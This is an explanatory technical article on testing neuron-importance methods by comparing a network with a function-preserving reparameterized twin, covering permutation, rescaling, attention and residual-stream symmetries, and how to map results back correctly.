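# Measuring agreement of important-neuron sets between a model and its reparameterized twin

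## What is a reparameterized twin, and what does comparing important neurons with it test?

A reparameterized twin of a neural network has different weights from the original but gives the same output on every input. Researchers build one by applying a known transformation to the original's weights, such as reordering the units in a layer. Because the two networks behave identically, researchers can use the twin to check a method for finding a model's most important neurons. They run the method on both networks, match the neurons picked in the twin to their counterparts in the original, and see whether the two sets agree.

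Researchers use lists of important neurons to say where a model stores a fact or does arithmetic, and to decide which neurons to delete or edit. If the list changes when the weights change but the function the network computes does not, then the list depends at least partly on the choice of weights. The main direct tests of this are in preprints from 2026.

### Units, importance scores and top-k sets

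A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A hidden unit, or neuron, is one position in a list between the input and the output. To compute the unit's value, called its activation, the network multiplies each number from the previous layer by an incoming weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The next layer multiplies the activation by the unit's outgoing weights, one for each number that the unit feeds into. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with the input.

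Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain many layers of this kind. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one coordinate of the activation vector inside such a layer. The language models in that study have between about 40 thousand and 2 million neurons each, too many to inspect by hand.

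Methods for finding important neurons give each neuron a score for how much it affects the output. The most direct method is ablation, which replaces the neuron's activation with zero or with its mean and measures the change in the output. But ablation takes a separate run of the model for every neuron. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an estimate that takes less computation. It multiplies the neuron's activation by a gradient, the rate at which the probability of the answer changes when the activation changes slightly. The product approximates how much that probability would change if the activation were set to zero.

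Once every unit has a score, the researcher chooses a number k and keeps the k highest-scoring units, called the top-k set. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), for example, the 40 top-scoring neurons on arithmetic prompts included between 60.7% and 93.3% of the neurons that earlier work had tied to arithmetic. Many studies then suppress the chosen units to see whether this impairs the behavior. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) follows these steps for legal reasoning, and lists earlier studies that used them to search for neurons connected with social bias, particular languages and cultures.

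A top-k set is a list of neuron positions, such as "layer 12, unit 3,071", and the network's behavior doesn't determine those positions.

### How different weights can compute the same function

Suppose a unit has incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v. On input x, it adds v × ReLU(w·x + b) to a sum in the next layer, as do the other units in its layer with their own weights and biases. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so two units can trade places without changing what the next layer receives, as long as each keeps its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this rule. Moving only some of these quantities would produce a different function.

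ReLU allows a second kind of change. For any positive number c, ReLU(c × z) equals c × ReLU(z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c therefore multiplies its activation by c on every input, and dividing its outgoing weight by c cancels the effect:

(v / c) × ReLU(c × (w·x + b)) = v × ReLU(w·x + b)

This is called positive rescaling. The factor c must be positive because a negative factor would turn positive sums into negative ones, which ReLU sets to zero.

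Both changes are function-preserving transformations, meaning changes of a network's weights that leave its output unchanged on every input. (Some papers use the physicists' term "gauge transformation".) Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of the subject, give the formal condition. If f(θ, x) is the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and g is the transformation, then

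f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x) for all weights θ and all inputs x.

They also require these transformations to form a mathematical group, so each one has an inverse that undoes it. The inverse lets a researcher carry a result from the twin to the original, which is called mapping back.

Every ordinary network has many twins, and the weights that training produced are only one of these equivalent versions. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) counts M! possible orderings for a layer of M units, which is 24 for a layer of four and more than three million for a layer of ten. Rescaling adds a continuous range of choices for every unit. Other architectures permit other rewritings, including rotations that mix units.

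*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) points out that ordinary engineering steps can produce such rewritings, even when no one is trying to expose a method's flaws. For example, some techniques for storing a model at lower numerical precision first even out the size of the weights in neighboring layers, which changes the scale of the units but not the model's function. If an engineer then ranks the model's components by gradient and deletes the lowest, the ranking depends on the scale set by the earlier step.

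### What the comparison isolates

The researcher first runs the method on the original model and records the top-k set. She then builds the twin, keeping a record of the transformation, and compares the outputs of the two networks. Kim, who audits gradient-based rankings of components such as attention heads, treats the audit as void if the outputs differ, because any difference in the rankings could then come from a difference in behavior. If the outputs agree, the researcher runs the same method on the twin with the same inputs and settings, maps the resulting set back to the original model's neurons, and compares the two sets.

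In practice the outputs never agree to the last digit, because a computer rounds slightly differently when it adds numbers in another order or on another scale. These rounding differences are easy to tell apart from a real mistake. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, relabeled the internal coordinates of seven models and compared their logits, the raw scores a model gives to its possible outputs, before and after. No logit changed by more than about 0.00013. When Sweeney applied to GPT-2 a transformation that its architecture does not permit, the error was 105.8.

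Because the inputs, outputs and transformation are all known, neither the data nor the model's behavior can explain why a method picks different important neurons in the twin. Either the method depends on the coordinates, or it does not reliably give the same result twice. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) applies this reasoning to pruning, the removal of units to make a network smaller. It attributes the difference to coordinates rather than behavior when two networks compute the same function but a score keeps different units in each.

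This sets the test apart from older checks on explanations, which, as Kim notes, alter the model or the input and look at whether the explanation changes. In those checks, the model's function or its input has changed, so a changed explanation may well be correct. Comparing a model with its twin also doesn't require knowing which neurons are truly important. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) tests a different quantity, the number of components that a statistical procedure retains from a model's activations, and treats no value of it as the true one. It requires only that models computing the same function get the same measurement.

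The second explanation, that the method is unstable, is easy to underestimate. Many methods sample their prompts or make other random choices, which can change the neurons they select. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, repeated its search for important components with five random seeds. In the model ESM-3, 9,461 neurons appeared in at least one of the five results, but only 3,394 appeared in four or more. Attention heads, which are much larger components, were far more consistent, with 149 of 180 appearing in four or more. A method that varies this much would select different neurons in a model and its twin even if it didn't depend on coordinates.

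Rounding can have a similar effect when the scores are very small. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), ablating a single neuron in a 250,880-neuron model typically changed the loss (the model's prediction error) by 0.000024. A sham perturbation the size of a rounding error gave a measurement floor of 0.0001, about four times as large. Rankings from two halves of the same data had a correlation of 0.059, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The tiny numerical differences between a model and its twin are probably enough to reorder neurons with scores like these.

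A control run can measure how much the results change because of the procedure's own randomness. Karasan repeated the procedure on the original, untransformed activations with a new random seed. This changed the component count in 74 of 1,200 cases (about 6%), compared with a median rate of 76% under reparameterization. Using the same seed for the model and its twin also helps, but it does not always remove the effect of randomness. If a method draws a random number for each position in a layer, and the twin's units are in different positions, the same numbers are assigned to different units.

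Separately trained models offer no such control, because they compute different functions and a researcher must guess which neurons correspond. Dravid and colleagues, for example, pair neurons whose activations correlate most strongly on the same inputs. If two lists of important neurons then disagree, the cause may be the method, the pairing or a real difference between the models.

### A network with four units

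A network with one hidden layer of four ReLU units feeding a single output is enough to show the construction. Over some set of inputs, the units have mean activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their outgoing weights are 0.5, 1.1, 2 and 0.9. A unit's contribution to the output is its activation times its outgoing weight, so the mean contributions are 2, 3.3, 4 and 0.9. The output is the sum of the contributions, with no bias, so its mean is 10.2.

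To make the twin, we first rescale units 1 to 4 by 0.2, 1, 1 and 8, multiplying each unit's incoming weights and bias by its factor and dividing its outgoing weight by the same factor. Unit 4's mean activation rises from 1 to 8 and its outgoing weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1125. Unit 1's mean activation falls from 4 to 0.8 and its outgoing weight rises from 0.5 to 2.5. Units 2 and 3 keep their values. We then move units 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2, each with all of its weights.

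| Original unit | Activation × weight in the original | Rescaled by | Position in the twin | Activation × weight in the twin | Contribution in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 0.5 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.8 × 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 × 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 3 × 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2 × 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 × 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 8 × 0.1125 | 0.9 |

In the twin, the four neurons have mean activations of 3, 8, 0.8 and 2, in that order, and outgoing weights of 1.1, 0.1125, 2.5 and 2. Their contributions are 3.3, 0.9, 2 and 4, which again add up to 10.2.

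The second network is a twin only if its output matches the original's on each input, so equal means are not enough. The outputs do match, because the rescaling cancels within every unit whatever the input is. For example, when the original's activations are 6, 0, 1 and 2, its output is 3 + 0 + 2 + 1.8 = 6.8. On the same input, the twin's activations, in its own order, are 0, 16, 1.2 and 1, and its output is 0 + 1.8 + 3 + 2 = 6.8.

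Mapping back to the original model uses the same record in reverse. Positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 of the twin hold original units 2, 4, 1 and 3, so a method that selects position 4 in the twin has selected original unit 3. Dividing the activations at those positions by 1, 8, 0.2 and 1 recovers the original values.

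## Which rewritings leave the function unchanged?

In the four-unit network, reordering and positive rescaling left the function unchanged because the units used ReLU. Other parts of a network permit other changes, but nearly every proof shows that a change to one set of weights is canceled by an opposite change to the next set.

The proofs are shorter when they treat a whole layer at once. If the input x is a row of numbers, a network with one hidden layer computes

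σ(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Column j of the matrix W₁ holds unit j's incoming weights, and row j of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. The activation function σ, such as ReLU, acts on each unit's sum separately.

### Hidden layers

Multiplying W₁ and b₁ on the right by an invertible matrix A (one that has an inverse, A⁻¹) turns the units' sums z into zA. The next layer can cancel this if some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(zA) = σ(z)B for every z. Replacing W₂ with B⁻¹W₂ then restores the output:

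σ(zA)B⁻¹W₂ = σ(z)BB⁻¹W₂ = σ(z)W₂

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of matrices A that have such a partner the intertwiner group of the activation function. They prove that A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a number, not mix them. The result holds for any nonlinear activation function that has a derivative at all but finitely many points, which covers the functions in common use.

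A small example shows why mixing fails. If two ReLU units have sums of 3 and −2, and A creates a new unit by adding them, the new unit's activation is ReLU(1) = 1. If the sums are 3 and −1 instead, it is ReLU(2) = 2. But the original activations are 3 and 0 in both cases, so no matrix B can produce both 1 and 2 from them. The general proof uses derivatives. If a new unit combined two sums, its rate of change with respect to the first would depend on the second, but in σ(z)B that rate depends only on the first.

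Reordering the units in a layer always leaves the network's function unchanged, because every unit in the layer uses the same activation function σ. Multiplying a unit's input by a number λ can leave it unchanged only if there is a number μ such that σ(λz) = μσ(z) for every z, and whether such a μ exists depends on σ.

For ReLU, λ can be any positive number, as in positive rescaling, and μ equals λ.

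BERT and GPT-2 both use GELU, a smooth function that looks much like ReLU. Its formula is GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Only λ = 1 works for GELU, so rescaling the units of a GELU network doesn't produce a twin. The condition requires Φ(λz)/Φ(z) to be the same number for every z, and λ must be positive because Φ only increases. As z grows, both probabilities approach 1, so the ratio must be 1 everywhere, which forces λ = 1. For example, doubling a unit's sum from 1 to 2 raises its activation from 0.841 to 1.954, but twice 0.841 is only 1.683. Godfrey and colleagues estimated that when the sums follow a standard normal distribution, the typical size of this error approaches about 0.127 times the factor for large factors.

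The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list this sign flip in their survey. No other rescaling works, because it would need tanh(λz) = μ tanh(z) for all z. For any nonzero λ, tanh(λz) levels off at 1 and −1, so μ must be 1 or −1, and comparing slopes at z = 0 gives λ = μ.

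Godfrey and colleagues also tested the ReLU rule on a small image classifier. They multiplied one layer's weights by either a random matrix from the ReLU group or a random rotation, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the rest. The rotation reduced accuracy significantly more. Adjusting the next weight matrix can exactly undo the reordering and rescaling from a ReLU-group matrix, but it can't undo a rotation for every input.

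These rules cover changes that preserve the function for any choice of weights. A particular trained network may have others. For example, if a ReLU unit outputs zero on every input, its outgoing weights can take any value.

### Linear layers and attention heads

When no activation function stands between two weight matrices, mixing is harmless. For any invertible matrix G,

(xW₁G + b₁G)G⁻¹W₂ + b₂ = (xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

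If a hidden layer is purely linear, a unit in the twin may be a linear combination of every unit in the original layer. Such layers are rare, but every attention head in a transformer contains two pairs of matrices that behave this way.

An attention head moves information between tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes. For each token, it computes a query q = xWq + bq from the token's vector x, and computes a key k and a value v in the same way with separate weights and biases. The score between two tokens is the dot product qkᵀ of one token's query with the other's key. The head converts these scores into a table of attention weights P, uses P to average the values, and multiplies the result by an output matrix Wo.

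The head uses queries and keys only through their dot products. Multiplying Wq and bq by G, and Wk and bk by the transposed inverse G⁻ᵀ, leaves every score as it was:

(qG)(kG⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = qGG⁻¹kᵀ = qkᵀ

The value and output matrices form the second pair. If V holds the values, one row per token, then multiplying Wv and bv by G and replacing Wo with G⁻¹Wo gives

P(VG)(G⁻¹Wo) = PVWo

Kim's audits use the simplest case, where G is a single positive number c for each head. Multiplying the query weights by c and dividing the key weights by c only rescales each coordinate, so it still matches the same coordinate in the twin. A general G mixes the coordinates within a head, though not across heads, so "coordinate 5 of this head's query" has no counterpart in the twin. Whole heads can also be reordered, because the layer adds up their contributions.

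Two common designs allow fewer rewritings. Rotary position embedding, used in many recent models, rotates each token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The matrix G must then give the same result whether it is applied before or after those rotations. This excludes most matrices, although Kim notes that a single factor per head still works. The rotations don't restrict the value-output pair. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so every head in the group needs a matching change.

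### SwiGLU layers

Between its attention layers, a transformer has MLP layers, which are hidden layers that process each token separately. Llama-style models use a gated version called SwiGLU. Each hidden unit computes two sums from the same input, a gate sum g and an "up" sum u. Its activation is SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU is another smooth function resembling ReLU. A "down" matrix holds the unit's outgoing weights.

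Kim rescales such a unit by multiplying its up weights by c and dividing its down weights by c, with the gate fixed. If v is one of the down weights,

(SiLU(g) × cu) × (v/c) = SiLU(g) × u × v

Sweeney points out that c can also be negative, because u never passes through the nonlinear function. Suppose SiLU(g) is 0.7, u is 2 and the down weight v is 0.5. The activation is 1.4 and its contribution is 0.7. With c = −3, the activation becomes −4.2 and the down weight becomes −1/6, so the contribution is still 0.7. Both the sign and the size of a SwiGLU unit's activation are therefore arbitrary. Reordering the units also leaves the function unchanged, provided that each unit's gate, up and down weights move together.

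### The residual stream

The changes so far affect one layer or one head. The residual stream is the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each token, and each attention and MLP layer adds its output to this vector. Changing its coordinates therefore requires changes throughout the model.

If h is the residual stream and Δ is a layer's output, the next layer receives h + Δ. Changing coordinates with a matrix G turns h into hG, so the layer's output must become ΔG for the sum to be (h + Δ)G. If two layers used different matrices, the model would be adding vectors written in different coordinates. *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) notes that a separate basis for each layer requires an extra matrix on the residual connection to convert between them. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small,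 randomly initialized transformer. One shared rotation left its predictions essentially unchanged, but a separate random rotation for each weight matrix changed them significantly.

Theorem 2.1 in Sweeney's 2026 preprint establishes which orthogonal matrices G leave the function unchanged. G is orthogonal if GGᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. These matrices are the rotations and reflections, which preserve the length of every vector.

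The first step is to replace each matrix W that takes the stream as input with GᵀW, which cancels the change because hGGᵀW = hW. Sweeney calls these "read" matrices. They are the query, key and value matrices, the MLP's up and gate matrices, and the final matrix that produces the logits. The biases stay the same.

The second step transforms the "write" matrices, whose output goes into the stream: the attention output matrix and the MLP's down matrix. Each W becomes WG and each bias b becomes bG, so the layer's output Δ becomes ΔG. If the biases are left untransformed, the twin no longer computes the same function. When Sweeney added biases to the first layer of TinyLlama, which normally has none, and didn't transform them, the logits changed by as much as 10.1.

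The third step, normalization, limits the choice of G. Most transformers normalize the stream before each layer, so normalizing hG must give the same result as normalizing h and then multiplying by G.

RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, divides h by the root mean square r of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate i by a learned number γᵢ, called its gain. An orthogonal G preserves the sum of squares, so r doesn't change. The gains are the obstacle. Let Γ be the matrix with the gains on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The twin needs new gains Γ′ such that

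(hG/r)Γ′ = (h/r)ΓG for every h, which means GΓ′ = ΓG

In row i and column j, this becomes Gᵢⱼγ′ⱼ = γᵢGᵢⱼ. Wherever Gᵢⱼ isn't zero, γ′ⱼ must equal γᵢ. A column with two nonzero entries would therefore require two of the original gains to be equal. If all the gains are distinct, each column has exactly one nonzero entry, and because G is orthogonal, that entry is 1 or −1. So G is a signed permutation, which reorders the coordinates and may flip the sign of any of them. Each gain moves with its coordinate and keeps its sign.

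For example, if two coordinates have gains 1 and 2, a 45-degree rotation would require a gain matrix GᵀΓG with 1.5 in both diagonal entries and off-diagonal entries of magnitude 0.5. RMSNorm stores only one number per coordinate, so it cannot represent the off-diagonal entries.

The same G has to pass through every normalization in the model, so two coordinates can mix only if their gains match in all of them. Sweeney checked the stored gains of five public models. Some individual layers had up to 345 coordinates with matching gains, but no pair matched in every layer. In those models, signed permutations are therefore the only orthogonal changes that leave the function unchanged while the gains stay in place.

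LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by gains and adds a bias. Reordering the coordinates leaves the mean unchanged, but flipping only some of their signs changes it. For example, the vector (3, 1, 2) has mean 2, so subtracting the mean gives (1, −1, 0). Flipping the first sign of the original vector gives (−3, 1, 2), which has mean 0, so subtracting the mean leaves it unchanged. The twin would need (−1, −1, 0) instead. If every sign flips, the mean flips too, and the twin only needs LayerNorm's bias negated to match. The only signed permutations that work with LayerNorm are therefore reorderings, with or without a flip of every sign. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, and the transformation that moved its logits by 105.8 was a set of independent sign flips.

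The fourth step joins the parts by induction. Multiplying the token embeddings, the vectors that start the stream, by G makes the stream begin as hG. If a layer receives hG, its read matrices cancel G, the layer computes what it did before, and its write matrices multiply its output by G. The next layer therefore also receives its original stream multiplied by G. The final read matrix cancels G, so the logits are unchanged. In models that use one matrix for both the embeddings and the logits, the rules for the embeddings and the final read matrix agree, so the matrix can still serve both purposes.

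### Absorbing the gains

The gains restrict G only because RMSNorm stores them separately from the weight matrices. A matrix W that receives the normalized stream can take them over, since

((h/r)Γ)W = (h/r)(ΓW)

The researcher folds the gains of each normalization into the matrices W that read its output, replacing each W with ΓW and setting the gains to 1. This leaves the model's output unchanged. Γ is now the identity matrix, so the condition GΓ′ = ΓG holds for every orthogonal G, with all the new gains also equal to 1. The researcher can therefore apply any rotation to the residual stream, using the same rules for the read and write matrices as before. Gong and colleagues give these rules for each matrix, restating a result from research on model compression.

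The gains should be absorbed before the rotation is applied. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, notes that if the gains stay in place, a general rotation preserves the function only approximately, with an error that depends on how widely the gains vary. If a model shares one matrix between the embeddings and the logits, the rewritten model must store two, because the last set of gains is absorbed into the logit matrix but not into the embeddings.

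LayerNorm needs more work because it still subtracts the mean after its gains are set to 1. That subtraction is compatible only with rotations that preserve the direction (1, 1, …, 1), up to sign. But subtracting the mean is a matrix multiplication, so the embeddings and write matrices can absorb it. The stream then always has mean zero, so RMSNorm gives the same result as LayerNorm and can replace it. Once the next matrices have also absorbed LayerNorm's gains and bias, every rotation works. In a small test, Gong and colleagues rotated a LayerNorm model with random rather than trained weights and found only a very small shift in its predictions. That may be good enough for designing a training algorithm, which is their purpose, but a twin must match the original model exactly.

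### Which units each rewriting touches

Rotating the residual stream changes the residual coordinates but not the hidden units of the MLP layers. If n is the normalized stream, each MLP unit's sum in the twin is

(nG)(GᵀWup) + bup = nWup + bup

Sweeney proves this for both plain and gated layers. The activations are identical, in the same positions and on the same scale, and so are the queries, keys and values. Absorbing the gains doesn't change them either. "Layer 12, unit 3,071" therefore refers to the same quantity in the model and its twin, so a claim about that unit must be the same for both, with no need to map units back. If a method selects different MLP neurons after such a rotation, and neither randomness nor rounding explains it, then its scores depend on the coordinates of the stream. This can happen, for example, if the scores use the unit's incoming weights, which differ in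 the twin even though they produce the same sum.

Conversely, reordering or rescaling the hidden units of an MLP layer leaves every residual coordinate unchanged. To see how changing the MLP neurons affects a list of them, a researcher has to rewrite the MLP layer. Sweeney shows that one twin can combine both changes. In a layer's up matrix, the residual change acts on the rows and the hidden-unit change acts on the columns, so they don't interfere.

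In the table, units match one to one if each unit in the twin corresponds to a single unit in the original, possibly with a different scale or sign.

| Network part | Allowed transformations | Do units still match one to one? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with ReLU | Permutation and positive rescaling | Yes, up to scale |
| Hidden layer with GELU | Permutation | Yes |
| Hidden layer with tanh | Permutation and sign flips | Yes, up to sign |
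| Linear layer | Any invertible matrix | Not in general |
| Query-key pair in an attention head | Any invertible matrix; far fewer with rotary position embedding | Not in general, though whole heads do |
| Value-output pair in an attention head | Any invertible matrix | Not in general, though whole heads do |
| SwiGLU hidden layer | Permutation, and up-down rescaling by any nonzero number | Yes, up to scale and sign |
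| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Permutation and one global sign flip | Yes, up to one shared sign |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm and distinct gains | Signed permutation | Yes, up to sign |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm after absorbing the gains | Any rotation | Not in general |

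## Should a claim about neurons stay the same or move with the transformation?

In the four-unit network, units 2 and 3 contribute most to the output. In its twin, the units in positions 1 and 4 contribute most. These are the same units, because the twin holds unit 2 in position 1 and unit 3 in position 4, so the list of important positions should change. Other results should stay the same. For example, removing those two units should reduce the output by the same amount in both networks. A researcher therefore needs to know, for each kind of result, whether it should change in the twin and how.

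### Invariance and equivariance

A result is invariant if the transformation leaves it unchanged, and equivariant if it changes in exactly the corresponding way. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, apply both ideas to explanations of a model's predictions. In one of their examples, a model detects abnormal heartbeats, and its prediction stays the same when the recording is shifted in time. The list of training examples that most influenced the prediction should then be invariant, while a map that highlights the important part of the recording should be equivariant, shifting with the recording.

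Their transformations act on the model's input, but the same definitions work for transformations of the weights. Let m(θ) be the result that a method gives for a network with weights θ, and let g be a function-preserving transformation. The method is invariant if, for every allowed g,

m(g·θ) = m(θ)

and equivariant if

m(g·θ) = ρ(g) m(θ)

Here ρ(g) is the change that g prescribes for this type of result. For a list of positions, ρ(g) replaces each old position with the new one. Undoing ρ(g) on both sides gives

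ρ(g)⁻¹ m(g·θ) = m(θ)

The left side is the twin's result after mapping back. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) changes nothing.

The researcher has to derive ρ(g) from the transformation alone, before she sees the results. If she chose it afterwards, she could make almost any two lists agree.

Kim uses the equivariant form as a criterion that a measurement of the function should agree between a model and its twin after correcting for the known relabelings and coordinate changes. The component count that Karasan tests should be invariant, because a count isn't attached to any particular neuron, so there is nothing to relabel.

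### What each kind of claim should do

Suppose unit i of the original model is at position π(i) in the twin, and its activation there is sᵢcᵢ times its original activation, where cᵢ is positive and sᵢ is 1 or −1. In the four-unit example, π sends units 1, 2, 3 and 4 to positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. The factors cᵢ are 0.2, 1, 1 and 8, and every sign sᵢ is 1.

| Result in the original | Correct result in the twin | How to map it back |
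|---|---|---|
| Output drop from ablating a named set of units | The same number | Nothing to do |
| List of important units | Each i becomes π(i) | Apply π⁻¹ to each position |
| Importance score for each unit | The same scores in a new order | For unit i, read the score at π(i) |
| Mean activation of each unit | Reordered and multiplied by sᵢcᵢ | For unit i, read the value at π(i) and divide by sᵢcᵢ |
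| Direction v in the residual stream | vG | Multiply by G⁻¹ |
| "Raising this coordinate makes refusals more likely" | "Lowering" instead of "raising" if the sign flips | Flip the claim back |

The first row holds only if the researcher ablates the same neurons in both networks. Setting units 2 and 3 to zero in the original lowers the mean output by 3.3 + 4 = 7.3. The size of this drop is invariant but the neurons' indices are equivariant, so she has to set positions 1 and 4 to zero in the twin to get the same drop. If she ablates positions 2 and 3 instead, she removes units 4 and 1, and the mean output falls by only 2.9.

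The list of important units should stay the same if the twin only rescales units without reordering them, because then π(i) = i. Asiaee tested this case on a small image classifier. In all ten runs, a score based on the model's output selected the same units in the original and the rescaled copy.

A direction is a list of numbers, one per coordinate, such as the average difference between a model's activations on two sets of prompts. Reordering the coordinates reorders these numbers, and flipping a coordinate's sign flips the sign of its number. Rescaling changes different kinds of direction in opposite ways. If a unit's activation is multiplied by 8, a difference of activations is also multiplied by 8, but the gradient with respect to that activation is divided by 8, because a change of 1 on the new scale is a change of only 1/8 on the old one. Kim derives the general rule for gradients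 from the chain rule. Signed permutations, which only reorder coordinates and flip signs, don't raise this problem because multiplying and dividing by −1 give the same result.

Signs matter for some claims about a coordinate and not for others. Sweeney gives the example of coordinate 17 in one model being minus coordinate 203 in an equivalent one. To reproduce the effect of raising coordinate 17, a researcher has to lower coordinate 203. But if she scores coordinates by multiplying activation and gradient, both factors change sign and their product doesn't. Writing h for the activations, ∇L for the gradient, ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and P for the reordering part of G,

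(hG) ⊙ (∇L G) = (h ⊙ ∇L)P

These scores only change places, so the permutation is enough to map a top-k list back.

Some claims name features rather than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct the residual stream from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Sweeney proves that if the autoencoder's weights are transformed along with the model's, every feature responds to each input exactly as before. A claim about what feature 2,357 responds to is then invariant. If a researcher instead trains a new autoencoder on the twin, the features may be in a different order, because an autoencoder has its own permutation symmetry.

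In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) suggest a more general way to state such claims, in which interpretability researchers specify an equivalence class, meaning the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. A quantity is identifiable up to that class if it is constant within the class and differs between classes. In the four-unit network, "two units account for 72% of the mean output" is true of every reordered or rescaled copy, but naming them as units 2 and 3 makes the claim true only of copies that keep those units in those two positions.

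### Mapping back step by step

For the top two contributors in the four-unit network, the procedure is as follows.

1. **Record the transformation while building the twin.** The record holds the permutation, the signs and the scales. Here the inverse permutation π⁻¹ sends positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 to units 2, 4, 1 and 3.
2. **Run the method afresh on the twin.** The contributions at positions 1 to 4 are 3.3, 0.9, 2 and 4, so the top-2 set is {1, 4}.
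3. **Apply the inverse.** π⁻¹ turns {1, 4} into {2, 3}.
4. **Compare with the original's answer.** The top-2 set there is also {2, 3}, so the two answers agree completely.

Mapping a direction from the twin back to the original model requires restoring its signs as well as the order of its coordinates. For example, suppose the residual stream has three coordinates, and the twin moves coordinates 1, 2 and 3 to positions 2, 3 and 1 and flips the sign of original coordinate 1. The direction (5, 1, 2) becomes (2, −5, 1). To map it back, the researcher reads positions 2, 3 and 1 in that order, which gives (−5, 1, 2), and then flips the sign of the first number to get (5, 1, 2).

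She also has to know whether her record lists signs by original coordinate or by position in the twin. Sweeney defines both conventions. In this example, the signs are (−, +, +) by original coordinate but (+, −, +) by position in the twin. If she applied the first list to the twin's positions, she would flip the 2 instead of the −5 and end up with (−5, 1, −2).

### Three common mistakes

It is easy to mistakenly use the permutation instead of its inverse, because some programs record the new position of each unit (3, 1, 4, 2) and others record the unit in each position (2, 4, 1, 3). Both lists contain the same four numbers.

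The mistake doesn't affect the top-2 set in the example, because applying π to {1, 4} gives {3, 2}, which is correct. It does affect the sets for k = 1 and k = 3. The top neuron in the twin is in position 4, which holds unit 3, but applying π gives unit 2. The top three are in positions 1, 3 and 4, which hold units 1, 2 and 3, but applying π gives units 2, 3 and 4.

The mistake doesn't show up with simple swaps, because a swap is its own inverse. In a layer with thousands of units in random order, it scrambles the list, so a method that depends only on the function appears to fail. A safer check is to map back a full list of known values. In the example, the contributions should return as 2, 3.3, 4 and 0.9, but mapping in the wrong direction returns 0.9, 4, 3.3 and 2.

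Dropping the transformation's sign flips doesn't affect a list of positions, but it can make a direction wrong. Suppose a direction has coordinates (0.6, 0.8) after reordering, and the transformation flips the sign of the second. The correct result is (0.6, −0.8), but dropping the flip leaves (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the angle between the two is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle.

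The cosine between the version without signs and the correct one is the sum of the squared coordinates that kept their sign, minus the sum of those that flipped, divided by the sum of all the squared coordinates. If the signs are random, the cosine averages zero. Sweeney shows that it also concentrates near zero when the direction is spread over many coordinates, so the two are usually almost perpendicular.

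The same mistake affects changes to the weights. If a column's sign should be flipped and isn't, the error is twice the column's size, and the squared error is four times its squared size. If half the signs are negative, the total squared error is on average twice the squared size of the whole change.

Sweeney measured the practical consequences with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained for one task, in this case classifying sentences as positive or negative. Sweeney trained each adapter on an original model and then moved it to a twin with a randomly reordered and sign-flipped residual stream.

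| Accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter on the original model | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Twin without the adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Twin, adapter copied unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Twin, adapter reordered without signs | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Twin, adapter reordered with signs | 0.944 | 0.950 |

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, reordering the adapter without the signs removed its entire benefit and did worse than leaving it untranslated. On TinyLlama, the adapter kept about a quarter of its benefit, although that test used only 200 sentences, compared with 872 for Qwen. With the signs included, both adapters worked essentially as well as on the original models.

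If the researcher carries the original model's scores to the twin's positions and then maps them back, she always recovers the same list, even if the scores are random. For example, ranking the four units by mean activation selects units 1 and 2 in the original. These units are in positions 3 and 1 of the twin, so mapping those positions back returns units 1 and 2. But when she measures the activations in the twin, the largest are in positions 2 and 1, which hold units 4 and 2. Reusing the original scores would have hidden this change in the ranking.

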